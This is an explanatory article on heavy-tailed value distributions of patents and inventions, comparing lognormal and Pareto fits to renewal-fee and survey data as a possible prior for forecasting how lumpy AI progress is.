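# Heavy-tailed value distributions of inventions, patents and scientific discoveries

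## Heavy tails and the size of inventions

Most patents earn their owners little or nothing, while a few earn fortunes. Citations to scientific papers are similarly unequal. Economists study this inequality by measuring each item in a large group of inventions, patents or papers and calculating what fraction of the group exceeds any given size. This gives a size distribution, whose upper end, the tail, contains the rare, very valuable items. A handful of these can be worth more than all the rest combined.

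The subject has also attracted people who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI). Nobody knows how large the next improvement in training AI models will be. But if past inventions across many fields follow a known distribution, a forecaster might use it as a prior, meaning the probabilities assigned to improvements of different sizes before seeing evidence about a particular one. The economist Robin Hanson reasoned along these lines in *How deviant recent AI progress lumpiness*, a 2018 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He used innovation in general as the guide to how "lumpy" AI progress is, meaning how far it comes in a few large advances instead of many small ones.

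If progress is lumpy, Hanson notes, a team that finds a big lump might jump far ahead of its rivals. *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023) links the frequency of sudden jumps to whether very powerful AI arrives gradually ("slow takeoff") or abruptly ("hard takeoff"). In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ask whether progress in the field comes from a series of small improvements or a few large ones. Yearly totals cannot distinguish these cases, because a tenfold gain over a year could come from one tenfold improvement or from about 24 improvements of 10% each (1.1^24 ≈ 10).

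In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026) estimate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did before. The faster fall alone is not enough to tell whether the cause is one big advance, many small ones or simply more computation. Lorica reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027. Pachocki has also proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on this loss and hold back at each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough, a plan that Kaplan (2026) discusses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the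 frontier*. This plan would be easier to run if single improvements rarely took a model past several limits at once.

### Normal, lognormal and Pareto distributions

The normal distribution, or bell curve, tends to appear when many small, independent influences add up. It is fully described by its mean and its standard deviation, which measures how widely values scatter around the mean. About 68% of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean, and only about one in 740 lies more than three above it. Adult height is roughly normal within each sex, and nobody is ten times as tall as the average. Some patents are worth more than ten times the average, so the bell curve is a poor model for patent values.

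A quantity has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm is normally distributed. This tends to happen when the quantity is a product of several factors. The return on an invention might be the size of its market, times the fraction of buyers it wins, times the profit on each sale, times the number of years before something better replaces it. The logarithm of the return is then the sum of the logarithms of these factors, so it is roughly normal.

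The log spread, σ, is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of value. Moving up by one standard deviation multiplies value by e^σ, which is 2.7 for σ = 1, 4.5 for σ = 1.5 and 7.4 for σ = 2. The mean of a lognormal is e^(σ²/2) times its median, so it is 1.6 times the median when σ = 1 and 7.4 times the median when σ = 2. When σ = 2, 84% of items are worth less than the mean.

In a Pareto distribution, or power law, the chance that an item's value exceeds x is (x₀/x)^α for any x above some minimum x₀. The exponent α is the tail index, and a lower index means a heavier tail. Each doubling of x divides the number of items above it by the same factor, 2^α, so the number halves when α = 1 and falls to a quarter when α = 2.

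Silverberg and Verspagen (2004), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, call a tail heavy when the probability of very large innovations declines more slowly than exponentially. Lognormal and Pareto distributions both pass that test, although some authors keep the word "heavy" for power laws alone. Here are the odds that a single item exceeds a given multiple of the average, for an exponential distribution and for one example of each heavy-tailed kind:

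| Multiple of the average | Exponential | Lognormal, σ = 1.5 | Pareto, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 90 | 1 in 160 |
| 100 | practically nil | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 5,200 |
| 1,000 | practically nil | 1 in 23 million | 1 in 160,000 |

An invention worth more than ten times the average is more likely under this lognormal than under the Pareto. Further out, the Pareto gives the higher probability, and at a thousand times the average it is about 140 times higher. A sample of a few thousand inventions will contain almost none that valuable, so both distributions may fit the sample reasonably well and still give very different forecasts of the extremes.

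The two families also differ in their moments. The k-th moment of a distribution is the average of the k-th power of the value: the first moment is the mean, and the variance depends on the second. Every moment of a lognormal is finite, however large σ is. A Pareto distribution has a finite k-th moment only if k is smaller than α:

| Tail index | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| α above 2 | finite | finite |
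| α above 1, up to 2 | finite | infinite |
| α of 1 or less | infinite | infinite |

Any actual list of patents has a finite average value, but if the distribution has an infinite mean, that average never converges as the list grows.

A Pareto tail is hard to distinguish from a lognormal one. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the fraction of items above each value traces a straight line of slope −α for a Pareto and a steadily steepening curve for a lognormal, but over a short range the curve looks straight. For a lognormal with σ = 2, the curve is as steep as a Pareto line with α of about 0.9 at the threshold of the top 10%, 1.3 at the top 1% and 1.7 at the top 0.1%. A researcher who has only the upper part of such a sample could easily estimate a low α and infer an infinite mean when the true mean is finite. The estimate would also depend on where the researcher made the cut.

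### How much the top tenth holds

A log spread and a tail index are in different units, so they cannot be compared directly. The top share avoids this problem by measuring the fraction of total value held by the most valuable items, usually the top 10%. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, used it to compare eight datasets on the returns to inventions and innovations.

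For a lognormal the top share depends only on σ. Rank inventions by the logarithm of their value, in standard deviations from the median. The invention at the lower edge of the top tenth stands 1.28 standard deviations up. Now count dollars instead of inventions. The dollars form a bell curve along the same line, with the same width, but its centre lies σ standard deviations higher, because valuable inventions account for more of the dollars. The part of this second curve above 1.28 is the top tenth's share:

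top 10% share = Φ(σ − 1.28)

Here Φ(z) is the fraction of a normal distribution below a point z standard deviations above its mean. For σ = 1, the top tenth of inventions holds Φ(−0.28), or 39%, of the total value. For σ = 1.5 it holds 59%, and for σ = 2 it holds 76%. With σ = 0 every invention is worth the same, so the top tenth holds 10%.

For a Pareto distribution with α above one, the top fraction p begins at the value x₀ × p^(−1/α). Items above any threshold are worth, on average, α/(α − 1) times that threshold. Multiply this average by p, divide by the mean of the whole distribution, and nearly everything cancels:

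top share = p^(1 − 1/α)

With p = 0.1 and α = 1.5, the exponent is one third and the top tenth holds 46% of the total. The share falls to 32% at α = 2 and rises to 68% at α = 1.2. The formula does not apply when α is 1 or below, because the mean is not finite. It also assumes that the data are Pareto from the smallest item upwards. If only the upper part is Pareto, the formula describes shares only within that part.

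Distributions with quite different tails can give the top tenth the same share of the value. That share is 46% under both the Pareto with α = 1.5 and a lognormal with σ = 1.19. But the top 1% hold 22% of the value under the Pareto and 13% under the lognormal, and the top 0.1% hold 10% and 3% respectively. To estimate how likely an enormous invention is, one needs the shape of the tail as well as the share of the top tenth.

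### What kind of value

Private value is what an invention or its patent is worth to the owner. These two values differ because a firm that loses its patent may still profit from the invention through secrecy or a head start over competitors. The patent is worth only the extra profit that comes from being able to exclude others. Renewal fees, owners' own estimates, stock prices and licence royalties are all evidence of private value, but they don't always distinguish the same thing, since some may reflect the value of the invention and others the value of the patent.

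Social value is an invention's worth to everyone, including its owner. It includes the benefits to customers who would have paid more than they did and to later inventors who build on the idea. It can be far higher than private value, as with a cheap vaccine, or lower, as when a product earns its money mainly by taking sales from a rival that was nearly as good. Social value is much harder to estimate than private value because no market price measures it.

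Scientific influence is different again, and is usually approximated by the number of citations. Hanson treats citations as a standard measure of research impact, on the view that bigger developments receive more of them. This is a reasonable rough guide, but researchers also cite papers for convenience or because everyone else does. Silverberg and Verspagen estimate the tails of patent citations and financial returns separately.

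Technical gain is the improvement in how well a device or method works, such as the fuel an engine saves or the computation an algorithm saves. It is only loosely related to monetary value. A method that cuts costs by 5% is worth a great deal to a company that spends billions on the process and almost nothing to a small workshop. Estimating the log spread of technical gains from the log spread of dollar values therefore requires a rule for converting dollar value into technical gain.

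The distribution also depends on whether value is measured ex ante, as people expect it beforehand, or ex post, as it turned out. An expectation averages over good and bad outcomes, so well-founded expectations vary less from one invention to the next than the outcomes do. Ten drug candidates with identical prospects have identical ex ante values, even if one later earns billions and nine fail. A forecaster needs the wider, ex post distribution to estimate how large the next improvement will turn out to be.

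### Compute-efficiency gains

A common measure of technical gain in machine learning is the compute-efficiency gain, m, the factor by which a better algorithm cuts the computation needed for the same result. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). The company calculates that its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, based on how their performance rises with computation. The gain is therefore m = 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3.

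The company can use the same improvement to get better performance instead of lower cost. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines "effective compute" as the efficiency gain times the computation used. In Davidson's example, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the new algorithms achieve as much as 10²⁶ FLOP with the old ones. Gundlach and colleagues use "algorithm" to cover the design of the network, the procedure that adjusts it during training, and the split of computation between a larger model and more data. Epoch AI also includes improvements in the training data.

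Gains that do not interfere multiply, so two improvements with m = 1.5 give a combined gain of 2.25. Because their logarithms add, a logarithmic scale suits compute savings as well as it suits the value of patents.

A single number is not enough when an improvement's gain is scale-dependent, meaning that it changes with the amount of computation used. Gundlach and colleagues therefore replace the fixed number m with a function f(C), chosen so that the new algorithm with computation C/f(C) matches the old algorithm with C. In Davidson's example, which again uses invented figures, "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each input, might give a gain of 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP and a gain of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. It would then look trivial in a small academic experiment and large in a company's biggest training run, so a forecast of the next improvement's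 size has to specify the amount of computation it applies to.

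## Patent renewal fees in Britain, France and Germany

Owners rarely sell patents, so most patents have no market price to show their value. In most countries, however, an owner must pay a fee every year to keep a patent in force, and the patent lapses for good if the owner misses a payment. Each payment therefore gives a little information about the patent's private value, because the owner must have thought keeping it was worth at least the fee.

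The economists Mark Schankerman and Ariel Pakes developed a way to estimate a whole distribution of patent values from patent owners' renewal decisions. In *Estimates of the Value of Patent Rights in European Countries* (1985), they applied it to nearly all patents in Britain, France and Germany since 1950, and they published the work as a journal article in 1986.

### The renewal model

In the model, a patent's annual return is the extra profit it brings its owner that year. Each patent has its own initial return, but all returns then shrink at the same yearly rate as rivals find ways around the patents and newer inventions replace the old ones. Because returns fall and renewal fees rise as a patent ages, a return that drops below the fee stays below it. The owner therefore does best to renew each year until the return no longer covers the fee.

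If returns decay at a rate δ and the fee at age t is C, the owner renews at that age only if the initial return was at least

C / (1 − δ)^t

The fraction of patents still in force after each fee is therefore the fraction whose initial return was above that threshold. Here is an example with invented fees, for 1,000 patents whose returns fall by 20% a year:

| Year | Fee | Part of initial return left | Initial return needed to renew | Patents lapsing | Patents still in force |
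|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80 | 80% | $100 | 271 | 729 |
| 2 | $160 | 64% | $250 | 229 | 500 |
| 3 | $512 | 51% | $1,000 | 322 | 178 |

Half of the patents lapse by the second year, so the median initial return is $250, and 17.8% of patents had initial returns above $1,000. If initial returns are lognormal, $1,000 is 0.92 standard deviations above the median on a log scale. The natural logarithm of 1,000/250 is 1.39, so the standard deviation of log returns is 1.39/0.92, or about 1.5. Given the first year's fee, a lognormal with this median and standard deviation predicts that 27% of patents will lapse in that year, which matches the observed share.

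Renewal data cannot show how returns are distributed among patents that are still renewed at the last fee. If the third fee in the example is the last, we know only that the remaining 178 patents had initial returns above $1,000. The lognormal implies that the top 1% of patents had initial returns above about $8,200. But a Pareto tail starting at $250, with a tail index of 0.75, could pass through the same two upper points. It would put the top 1% above about $48,000, and its mean would be infinite.

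The example takes the rate of decay as given, but Schankerman and Pakes had to estimate it together with the median and log spread. They searched for the values that brought the predicted renewal rates closest to the actual ones.

### Estimates for three countries

Schankerman and Pakes had only totals from the patent offices, which gave the number of patents applied for each year and the number renewed at each age. A typical yearly cohort contained about 37,000 patents each in Britain and France and 21,000 in Germany. In Britain and France, owners let more than half their patents lapse by age eight, and only a quarter survived past age thirteen. Since the fees were modest, most of these patents can't have been worth much.

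The economists tried three shapes for the distribution of initial returns: the lognormal, the Weibull (a flexible family that includes the exponential) and the Pareto–Levy, which has a power-law tail. The lognormal fitted best in all three countries, on two different measures of fit. These are their estimates, with money values in 1980 dollars for patents that were applied for in 1970 and survived to age five:

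| | Britain | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log spread of initial returns | 1.49–1.57 | 1.93 | 1.43–1.46 |
| Median value | $1,861 | $897 | $5,710 |
| Mean value | $6,963 | $6,656 | $19,124 |
| Threshold of the top 10% | $16,125 | $13,682 | $45,370 |
| Threshold of the top 1% | $82,475 | $101,743 | $208,061 |

Value here means all later returns minus fees, discounted at 10% a year. Value is distributed slightly more unequally than initial returns, because a patent that earns more each year also tends to stay in force longer. The ratio of the top 1% threshold to the median implies spreads in log value of about 1.6 for Britain, 2.0 for France and 1.5 for Germany.

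The German values are higher partly because the German data cover only granted patents, and the German office granted only about 35% of applications. The British and French data cover all applications, of which Britain granted 83% and France 93%. Stricter examination probably removed many of the weakest German applications, which would raise the average value and reduce the spread.

The log spreads in the table come from versions of the model that let average returns differ between cohorts. This matters a great deal for France, where Schankerman and Pakes estimated a log spread of 2.87 instead of 1.93 when they treated all cohorts as having the same distribution. Under a lognormal, the top tenth of patents would hold 94% of initial returns with the higher spread and 74% with the lower one. The lower spread is the better estimate because the data strongly rejected the assumption that cohorts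 were alike, but it still has a standard error of 0.24.

These figures measure the value of the patents, not of the inventions they protect. From age five onwards, the patents of the 1970 cohort were worth only about 6% of what businesses in each country spent on research and development that year. Most of the return on that spending must have come from other sources.

### Patents as options

People often apply for a patent before they know whether the idea will work or sell, but the simple model assumes that owners know from the start what their patents will earn. *Patents as Options* (Pakes, 1986) allows for this uncertainty. In its model, the renewal fee buys the coming year's return and the option to renew the next year. An owner may sensibly pay $50 to keep a patent that now earns $20 if there is a good enough chance of finding a more profitable use for it.

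Each year has one of three outcomes. The owner may discover that the idea will never make money and let the patent lapse. The owner may learn nothing useful, and the return decays as before. The owner may find a better use, and the return rises to a new level drawn from an exponential distribution. Large improvements become less likely each year, which fits with owners trying the most promising uses first. The initial returns are again lognormal.

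Pakes could not write down a formula for the renewal rates this model implies, so he simulated 20,000 patents at a time and adjusted the model's seven parameters until the simulated lapses matched the real ones as closely as possible. For France and Germany, the mean squared error was about half that of a version without learning.

In the French estimates, about 18% of owners found a better use in the first year and 6% discovered that their patent was worthless. The average annual return on patents still in force rose from $380 in the first year to $1,415 in the second. The proportion of patents earning more than $5,000 a year rose from 1% in the first year to 7.5% in the third. By the fifth year, owners had almost nothing left to learn. Schankerman and Pakes could therefore use the simpler model, because they left out the earliest renewals.

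A simulated patent's ex post value is the sum of its discounted returns minus the fees. The top 10% of patents held 69% of the total value in France, 56% in Britain and 47% in Germany. The median French patent was worth $534, and the mean was more than ten times that. Pakes gave little attention to the British estimates. British renewals begin at age five, when most of the learning is over, so the data could not determine all seven parameters.

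The simpler model ranks the countries in the same order but gives somewhat more inequality. Its log spreads imply that the top tenth of patents held about 74% of initial returns in France, 61% in Britain and 57% in Germany. American patents seem to fall within this range. *Apportioning Value In Patent Portfolio License And Sale Agreements* (Vigil and Zhang, 2022) reviews an analysis by Barney of about 70,000 US patents issued in 1986. Barney's estimates, also based on renewal decisions, give the top tenth 70% of the value.

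### Differences between technologies

A single figure for a whole country could conceal large differences between industries. This matters for Robin Hanson's use of innovation in general as a guide to AI. Schankerman (1991), in *How Valuable Is Patent Protection?*, applied the simpler renewal model to four fields of technology in France, using patents applied for from 1969 onwards. Vigil and Zhang later calculated top-10% shares from the published version of his results, by fitting a lognormal to the upper part of each distribution:

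| Field | Log spread of initial returns | Top 5% share, at least | Top 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | 1.36 | 34% | 55% |
| Chemicals | 1.51 | 38% | 61% |
| Mechanical | 2.10 | 50% | 76% |
| Electronics | 2.34 | 55% | 80% |

The electronics shares exclude patents of Japanese origin, which were exceptionally valuable. Including them, the top tenth of electronics patents held 86% of the value. The top-5% shares are minimums because Schankerman valued each patent at the bottom of its bracket. By the same method, the top 1% of electronics patents held 24% of the value, compared with about 42% on the lognormal curve that Vigil and Zhang fitted.

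The estimates for electronics are also very imprecise. Schankerman estimated that a patent had to be worth about $481,000 to be in the top 1%, with a standard error of about $539,000. The difference between the fields is clearer in the log spreads, whose standard errors are 0.10 for pharmaceuticals and 0.22 for electronics.

The estimated values of drug patents are the least unequal and the lowest on average, which is surprising because surveys find that drug companies rely on patents more than most firms do. Schankerman attributes this mainly to the French government's control of patented medicine prices since 1945. Price controls lower the value of all drug patents, probably most for the biggest successes, because regulators would not allow enormous profits on an important drug.

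Evidence from other countries supports this explanation. Vigil and Zhang report estimates by Deng for patents filed at the European Patent Office between 1980 and 1985, covering ten countries. The most valuable tenth of patents held 85% of the value in pharmaceuticals and 86% in electronics, so the large gap in the French data was almost absent. But controls on medicine prices cannot explain why French chemical patents were also much less unequal in value than mechanical or electronic ones. Fields may well differ, but a ranking from one country's patents is a poor guide to the size of the differences elsewhere.

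The average value of West German patents also differed by field. Lanjouw (1998), in *Patent Protection in the Shadow of Infringement*, studied patents on computers, textiles, combustion engines and pharmaceuticals with a model that includes learning and the legal costs of stopping infringers. In an earlier version of this work, the average value of patents from 1975 ranged from 17,500 to 49,700 Deutschmarks across fields, according to *How to Count Patents and Value Intellectual Property*, a review by Lanjouw, Pakes and Putnam (1996). Patent values were considerably skewed in the fields studied.

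### The patents that never lapse

Renewal data are least informative about the most valuable patents. In Schankerman's French data, the fee at age nineteen was only about $400, so an owner earning $500 a year from a patent would pay it, as would one earning $500,000. Lanjouw and colleagues call the patents that reach the legal limit an "open ended" group because no fee puts an upper bound on their returns.

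Schankerman and Pakes noted that much of the total value lies in the tail, where their model assigns values by extending the lognormal curve beyond the data. The lognormal's better fit doesn't show that it describes the tail correctly, because they measured fit across all the renewal rates, and a curve can fit well overall and still be wrong for the most valuable patents.

Re-estimating the model without the final one, two or three years of renewals tested how much the results depended on the last few fees. The mean value changed by about 10% at most in France and Germany, but in Britain it rose by 32% when three years were left out. This is mildly reassuring about the average, but every version assumed a lognormal distribution, so the test cannot show whether the true tail is heavier than that.

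The assumed shape of the distribution affects the estimates. The two models roughly agree about the top tenth of patents but diverge further up. In the French estimates of Schankerman and Pakes, the threshold of the top 1% is 3.7 times that of the top 5%, compared with 2.1 times in those of Pakes. The German ratios are 2.7 and 1.8. The two studies used largely the same renewal records, but Pakes assumed that the gains from finding a better use are exponentially distributed, and these gains produce many of the high returns in his model. Pakes warned that many other models might fit the data as well as his and have quite different implications.

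Lanjouw and colleagues found a similar disagreement about patents that owners renewed for the full term. Pakes estimated that these were worth about twice as much, on average, as patents that lapsed one year earlier, while Lanjouw estimated that they were worth only about 50% more. The reviewers had expected the models to differ most for this group.

Pakes and Simpson (1989), in *Patent Renewal Data*, reduced the dependence on assumptions by developing tests of whether one group of patents is more valuable than another without assuming a lognormal or any other particular distribution. Applying these tests to patents in Norway and Finland, they found clear differences between industries. They also showed that researchers could in principle infer from renewal data the whole process by which returns change over time if fees varied enough, but actual fees vary too little.

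Fees remain small compared with the value of a successful patent. A large American company pays $2,150, $4,040 and $8,280 for a patent's three renewals, according to the legal news service MLex. The annual fee for a European unitary patent, which covers several countries, rises from €35 in the second year to €4,855 in the twentieth. *How Value-Based Patent Fees May Shape IP Strategies* (Sobolski, Peters and Hlavka, 2025) describes reports that the US government was considering a charge of 1% to 5% of a patent's assessed value. Such a charge could make owners of even very valuable patents consider whether to renew them, although the results would depend on how officials assessed the patents.

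Researchers have also begun to use renewal records to train machine-learning systems that estimate the value of individual patents. *ERA-IT* (2025) uses each decision on whether to pay a renewal fee as a label, on the grounds that paying is a more reliable signal of value than talk. Like the older estimates, these labels do not separate two patents renewed for the full term, even if one earned a thousand times as much as the other. To tell them apart, researchers need other information, such as the owners' own estimates of value.

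## Asking owners and inventors what a patent is worth

Renewal data cannot rank full-term patents, so for *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions* (1997), Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel asked the owners what their patents were worth. They studied German patents that West German and American owners had applied for in 1977 and kept in force for the full term, until 1995. By then the fees on each patent totaled 16,075 Deutschmarks (DM).

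The researchers asked for the lowest price at which the holder would have sold the patent if they had known the later profits in advance. The question concerns ex post private value. The answers should come close to the value of the invention itself, not just of the legal protection, because an owner who sells a patent may lose the right to use the idea.

### Full-term German patents

*Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation* (Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies, 2000) reports results for 772 German and 222 American inventions. Detailed interviews provided figures for the most valuable German patents. The American values were available only in bands, and the highest band had no upper limit.

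The top tenth of the German patents held 88% of the total value. The top tenth of the American patents held 81% if those in the highest band averaged $200 million, and 85% if they averaged $250 million. Lognormal distributions with these top shares would have log spreads of about 2.5 for the German patents and 2.2 to 2.3 for the American ones.

These shares are much higher than the 47% to 57% that the renewal models gave for Germany. One reason may be that the survey measures the value of the invention, not just the patent. Another may be that it has actual answers for the most valuable patents.

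### Testing the lognormal

Harhoff and his co-authors compared three distributions. The lognormal has two adjustable parameters, and their version of the Pareto has one. The third, the Singh–Maddala distribution, has three, and the chance that a value exceeds x is

[1 + (x/b)^a]^(−q)

For large x, this behaves like a Pareto distribution with tail index a × q, but it can take a different shape at lower values.

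The economists compared how well the three families fit the same answers, using graphs and maximum likelihood, a method that finds the parameters that make the observed values most probable. The lognormal appeared to fit best, even though the Singh–Maddala had an extra parameter to adjust.

Apart from a single patent worth about a billion marks, the German values curve downwards on logarithmic scales instead of following the straight line of a Pareto distribution. Scherer and his co-authors also fitted a straight line to the 81 most valuable German patents and found a slope equivalent to a tail index of 0.87. A lognormal with σ = 2.5 would give about the same slope, since it is as steep as a Pareto line with an index of 0.7 at the threshold of the top 10% and 1.1 at the top 1%.

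The curve does not rule out a Pareto distribution, however, because links between patents can bend a straight line. Scherer and colleagues showed this in simulations of sets of 200 patents with Pareto values and a tail index of 0.5. They put the patents in random order, then raised or lowered each value by a random fraction of its neighbours' values. A very valuable patent could therefore greatly change the value of a minor neighbour, which had little effect on it in return. These links made the line distinctly curved, but the curve was slight when they could only add value.

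### The PatVal-EU survey

A much larger survey, PatVal-EU, covered patents of all kinds, not only those that had lasted the full term. Its researchers contacted the inventors of 27,531 patents in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom. All were granted by the European Patent Office, and nearly all dated from 1993 to 1997. *Everything you Always Wanted to Know About Inventors (But Never Asked)* (Giuri, Mariani and colleagues, 2006) reports that the inventors returned 9,216 questionnaires covering 9,017 patents between May 2003 and January 2004. The researchers later added Denmark and Hungary, which brought the total to 9,550 patents.

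Each inventor estimated the lowest price the owner should have demanded for the patent from a potential competitor on the day of the grant, given everything known by the time of the survey. The questionnaire offered ten bands, from under €30,000 to over €300 million. The researchers chose inventors because their names and addresses appear on patents, whereas a manager who knew about the patent would have been hard to identify and might have left the company.

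Gambardella, Harhoff and Verspagen (2008) give the best-known summary of the results in *The Value of European Patents*. They estimate a mean above €3 million, a median of about a tenth of the mean, and a mode, or most common value, of a few thousand euros. If values are lognormal, the ratio of the mean to the median is e^(σ²/2), so a ratio of 10 implies a σ of about 2.1. The top tenth of patents would then hold 81% of the value.

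The estimated mode of a few thousand euros also fits a lognormal, but it is weak support for one. A lognormal's mode is its median divided by e^(σ²), which is 100 here, so a median of €300,000 gives a mode of €3,000. However, the lowest band runs up to €30,000, so the answers alone are not enough to locate a mode that small, and the estimate must depend on the curve the researchers fitted.

The answers in each band allow a better test. They appear in the project's final report, *The Value of European Patents* (2005), by Gambardella, Giuri and Mariani. The last column below shows a lognormal with a median of €375,000, roughly the median of these answers, and σ = 2.15:

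| Value of the patent | Share of answers | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Under €30,000 | 7.9% | 12.0% |
| €30,000–100,000 | 17.4% | 14.9% |
| €100,000–300,000 | 20.7% | 18.9% |
| €300,000–1 million | 21.8% | 21.7% |
| €1–3 million | 15.5% | 15.7% |
| €3–10 million | 9.6% | 10.3% |
| €10–30 million | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| €30–100 million | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| €100–300 million | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Over €300 million | 0.8% | 0.1% |

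The lognormal fits the middle of the distribution well but fits poorly at the top, where there are about eight times as many patents worth over €300 million as it implies. Even if every patent is worth only the minimum for its band, the mean is about €4.6 million, and half of that comes from patents in the top band.

The upper part of the distribution looks much more like a Pareto. Of the patents, 16.8% are worth more than €3 million, 3.5% more than €30 million, and 0.77% more than €300 million. Each tenfold increase in the threshold divides the share by almost the same factor, 4.8 and then 4.6, which corresponds to a tail index of about 0.67. Under the lognormal, the factors would be about 8 and then more than 20. Silverberg and Verspagen also obtained tail indices below one from Dutch and British survey answers.

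Both surveys show extremely unequal values, but they suggest different shapes for the upper tail. The German study covers far fewer patents, so it is less likely to reveal a rare excess of huge values. But its highest figures come from detailed interviews, where the interviewer could challenge an implausible number, while PatVal inventors only had to choose a value band. If about one inventor in 150 wrongly chose the highest band, those errors would account for PatVal's entire excess over the lognormal.

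### Guesswork and enthusiasm

Random errors make patent values look more spread out than they are, because some inventors guess too high and others too low. If the true values and the errors are both lognormal, the variance of the log errors adds to σ². If the true values have a Pareto tail instead, lognormal errors leave the tail index unchanged, but more patents appear to exceed any given high value.

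The French part of PatVal gives some idea of the size of these errors, because it collected valuations of 354 patents from both the inventor and the company or institution that owned the patent. The two respondents chose the same band for 110 patents and were at most one band apart for 241. Each band is about three times as high as the one below it, so even valuations one band apart can differ substantially.

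Gambardella and colleagues found that inventors' and managers' answers had similar distributions overall. This is reassuring about bias but not about random error, because two groups that guess equally badly can produce the same distribution, and both will be wider than the distribution of true values. The published counts imply a correlation of only about 0.5 between the bands that inventors and managers chose. If the two groups made independent errors of similar size, the log spread of the true values would be about 1.3, compared with about 1.9 for the inventors' answers.

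Removing the same amount of error from the whole PatVal survey would reduce its log spread from 2.1 to about 1.7, and the top tenth's share from 81% to 66%. This correction is rough, because inventors and managers in the same company may share mistaken optimism, in which case the errors are larger than the comparison suggests. The comparison also doesn't measure errors in the highest band, since neither group put any of the 354 patents there.

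Inventors may also overrate their own work. The French inventors chose slightly higher bands on average than the managers did, equivalent to valuing patents nearly 20% more. Most of the difference came from large firms, where inventors may know less about the business. If everyone exaggerates by the same percentage, the log spread and tail index do not change, but a few very large exaggerations would make the tail heavier. Gambardella, Harhoff and Verspagen (2012), in *The Economic Value of Patent Portfolios*, acknowledge that particularly excited inventors may inflate their answers.

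### Hindsight and the open top band

Both surveys asked people to use hindsight, but the German respondents had more of it because their patents had run their full course. PatVal inventors answered about six to eleven years after their patents' starting dates, when many patents still had years to run. Gambardella and his co-authors argue that most of the important information would have emerged by then. Their data would still miss any later successes or failures, which should make the PatVal tail somewhat too thin, since expectations vary less than outcomes.

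Grouping the answers into bands has little effect on the spread of log values. Replacing every value with the middle of its band, on a logarithmic scale, would raise a σ of 2.1 by only about 1%. The open top band is a bigger problem, because a patent worth €301 million and one worth €10 billion both fall in it. Valuing all the patents in this band at €300 million thins the tail, while assigning them a higher average requires an assumption about the tail, which the survey is supposed to measure.

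### Which patents the surveys include

Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel surveyed only patents that ran to full term. *Citation Frequency and the Value of Patented Innovation*, which is based on the same survey, reports that these are more valuable than patents that lapse earlier. Leaving out the less valuable patents raises the average value, but it usually makes the remaining values less unequal. If all patents followed a lognormal distribution with σ = 2, the top tenth would hold 76% of the value. If only the most valuable quarter of those patents lasted the full term, the top tenth of that quarter would hold 57% of the quarter's value. The top tenth's share among all German patents may therefore be higher than the 88% found in the survey. If values followed a Pareto distribution throughout, leaving out the least valuable patents would not change the top tenth's share.

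PatVal has the opposite problem. To learn more about valuable patents, the researchers included extra patents that other patents had cited or that someone had formally opposed. These made up 43.2% of the final sample but only 28.5% of the patents it was meant to represent. Giuri and colleagues report that correcting for this and for non-response mainly affects a small share of patents at the very top. The extra patents make the measured tail heavier, but they cannot explain all of it. Even if every patent in the highest band was cited or opposed, weighting them correctly would reduce that band's share from 0.77% to about 0.5%, still about five times what the lognormal implies.

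About two-thirds of the PatVal questionnaires went unanswered, and the effect is harder to predict. Inventors may have been less willing to spend time on a patent that came to nothing. Losing those answers would raise the median and, as with full-term patents, probably reduce the measured inequality. A company with an exceptionally profitable patent might also prefer not to discuss it, which would leave too few very valuable patents in the sample. But if success made inventors more willing to reply, the sample would contain too many of them. The researchers could correct for characteristics recorded in patent documents, but these predict value poorly. Four standard indicators together explain only 2.7% of the variation in surveyed value.

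### Patents that depend on each other

About 44% of the PatVal patents belonged to a group whose members depended on each other technically or for their value, which makes it hard to value any one patent separately. If a product needs five patents, losing any one might cost the owner all the profit. Each of the five inventors could then reasonably report the whole profit as the value of their patent. Counting the same profit five times fattens the tail of patent values. If the inventors instead divide the profit between the patents, one large success becomes five moderate ones, and the tail is thinner.

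The researchers also asked what whole groups of patents were worth. About 22% of the groups were worth €30 million or more, compared with 3.5% of single patents. Gambardella, Giuri and Mariani describe group values as less skewed than the values of single patents. The group may be the better unit for forecasting, because a useful advance often consists of several inventions that work together.

A patent's value also depends on its owner's other assets. Gambardella notes in *Patent Value* that a patent can be worth more to one company than to another, and that it loses value if complementary assets become less valuable. A small improvement to a best-selling product might therefore be in the top band because of the product's sales. The value added by those sales is part of the patent's private value, but it makes the tail heavier than that of the distribution of technical gains.

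Payment records can be used to check survey answers. German law requires employers to compensate employees for their inventions, and *German employee inventors' compensation records* uses records of these payments to estimate what companies earned by using patented inventions. The estimates are considerably lower than those from surveys, and most patents had little or no realised value. The survey answers are not necessarily too high, because the records mainly measure the value of using an invention and leave out other benefits, such as keeping competitors from using it. A small group of patents still accounts for the vast majority of the returns, so the inequality does not come only from people's guesses.

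## Stock-market reactions to American patent grants

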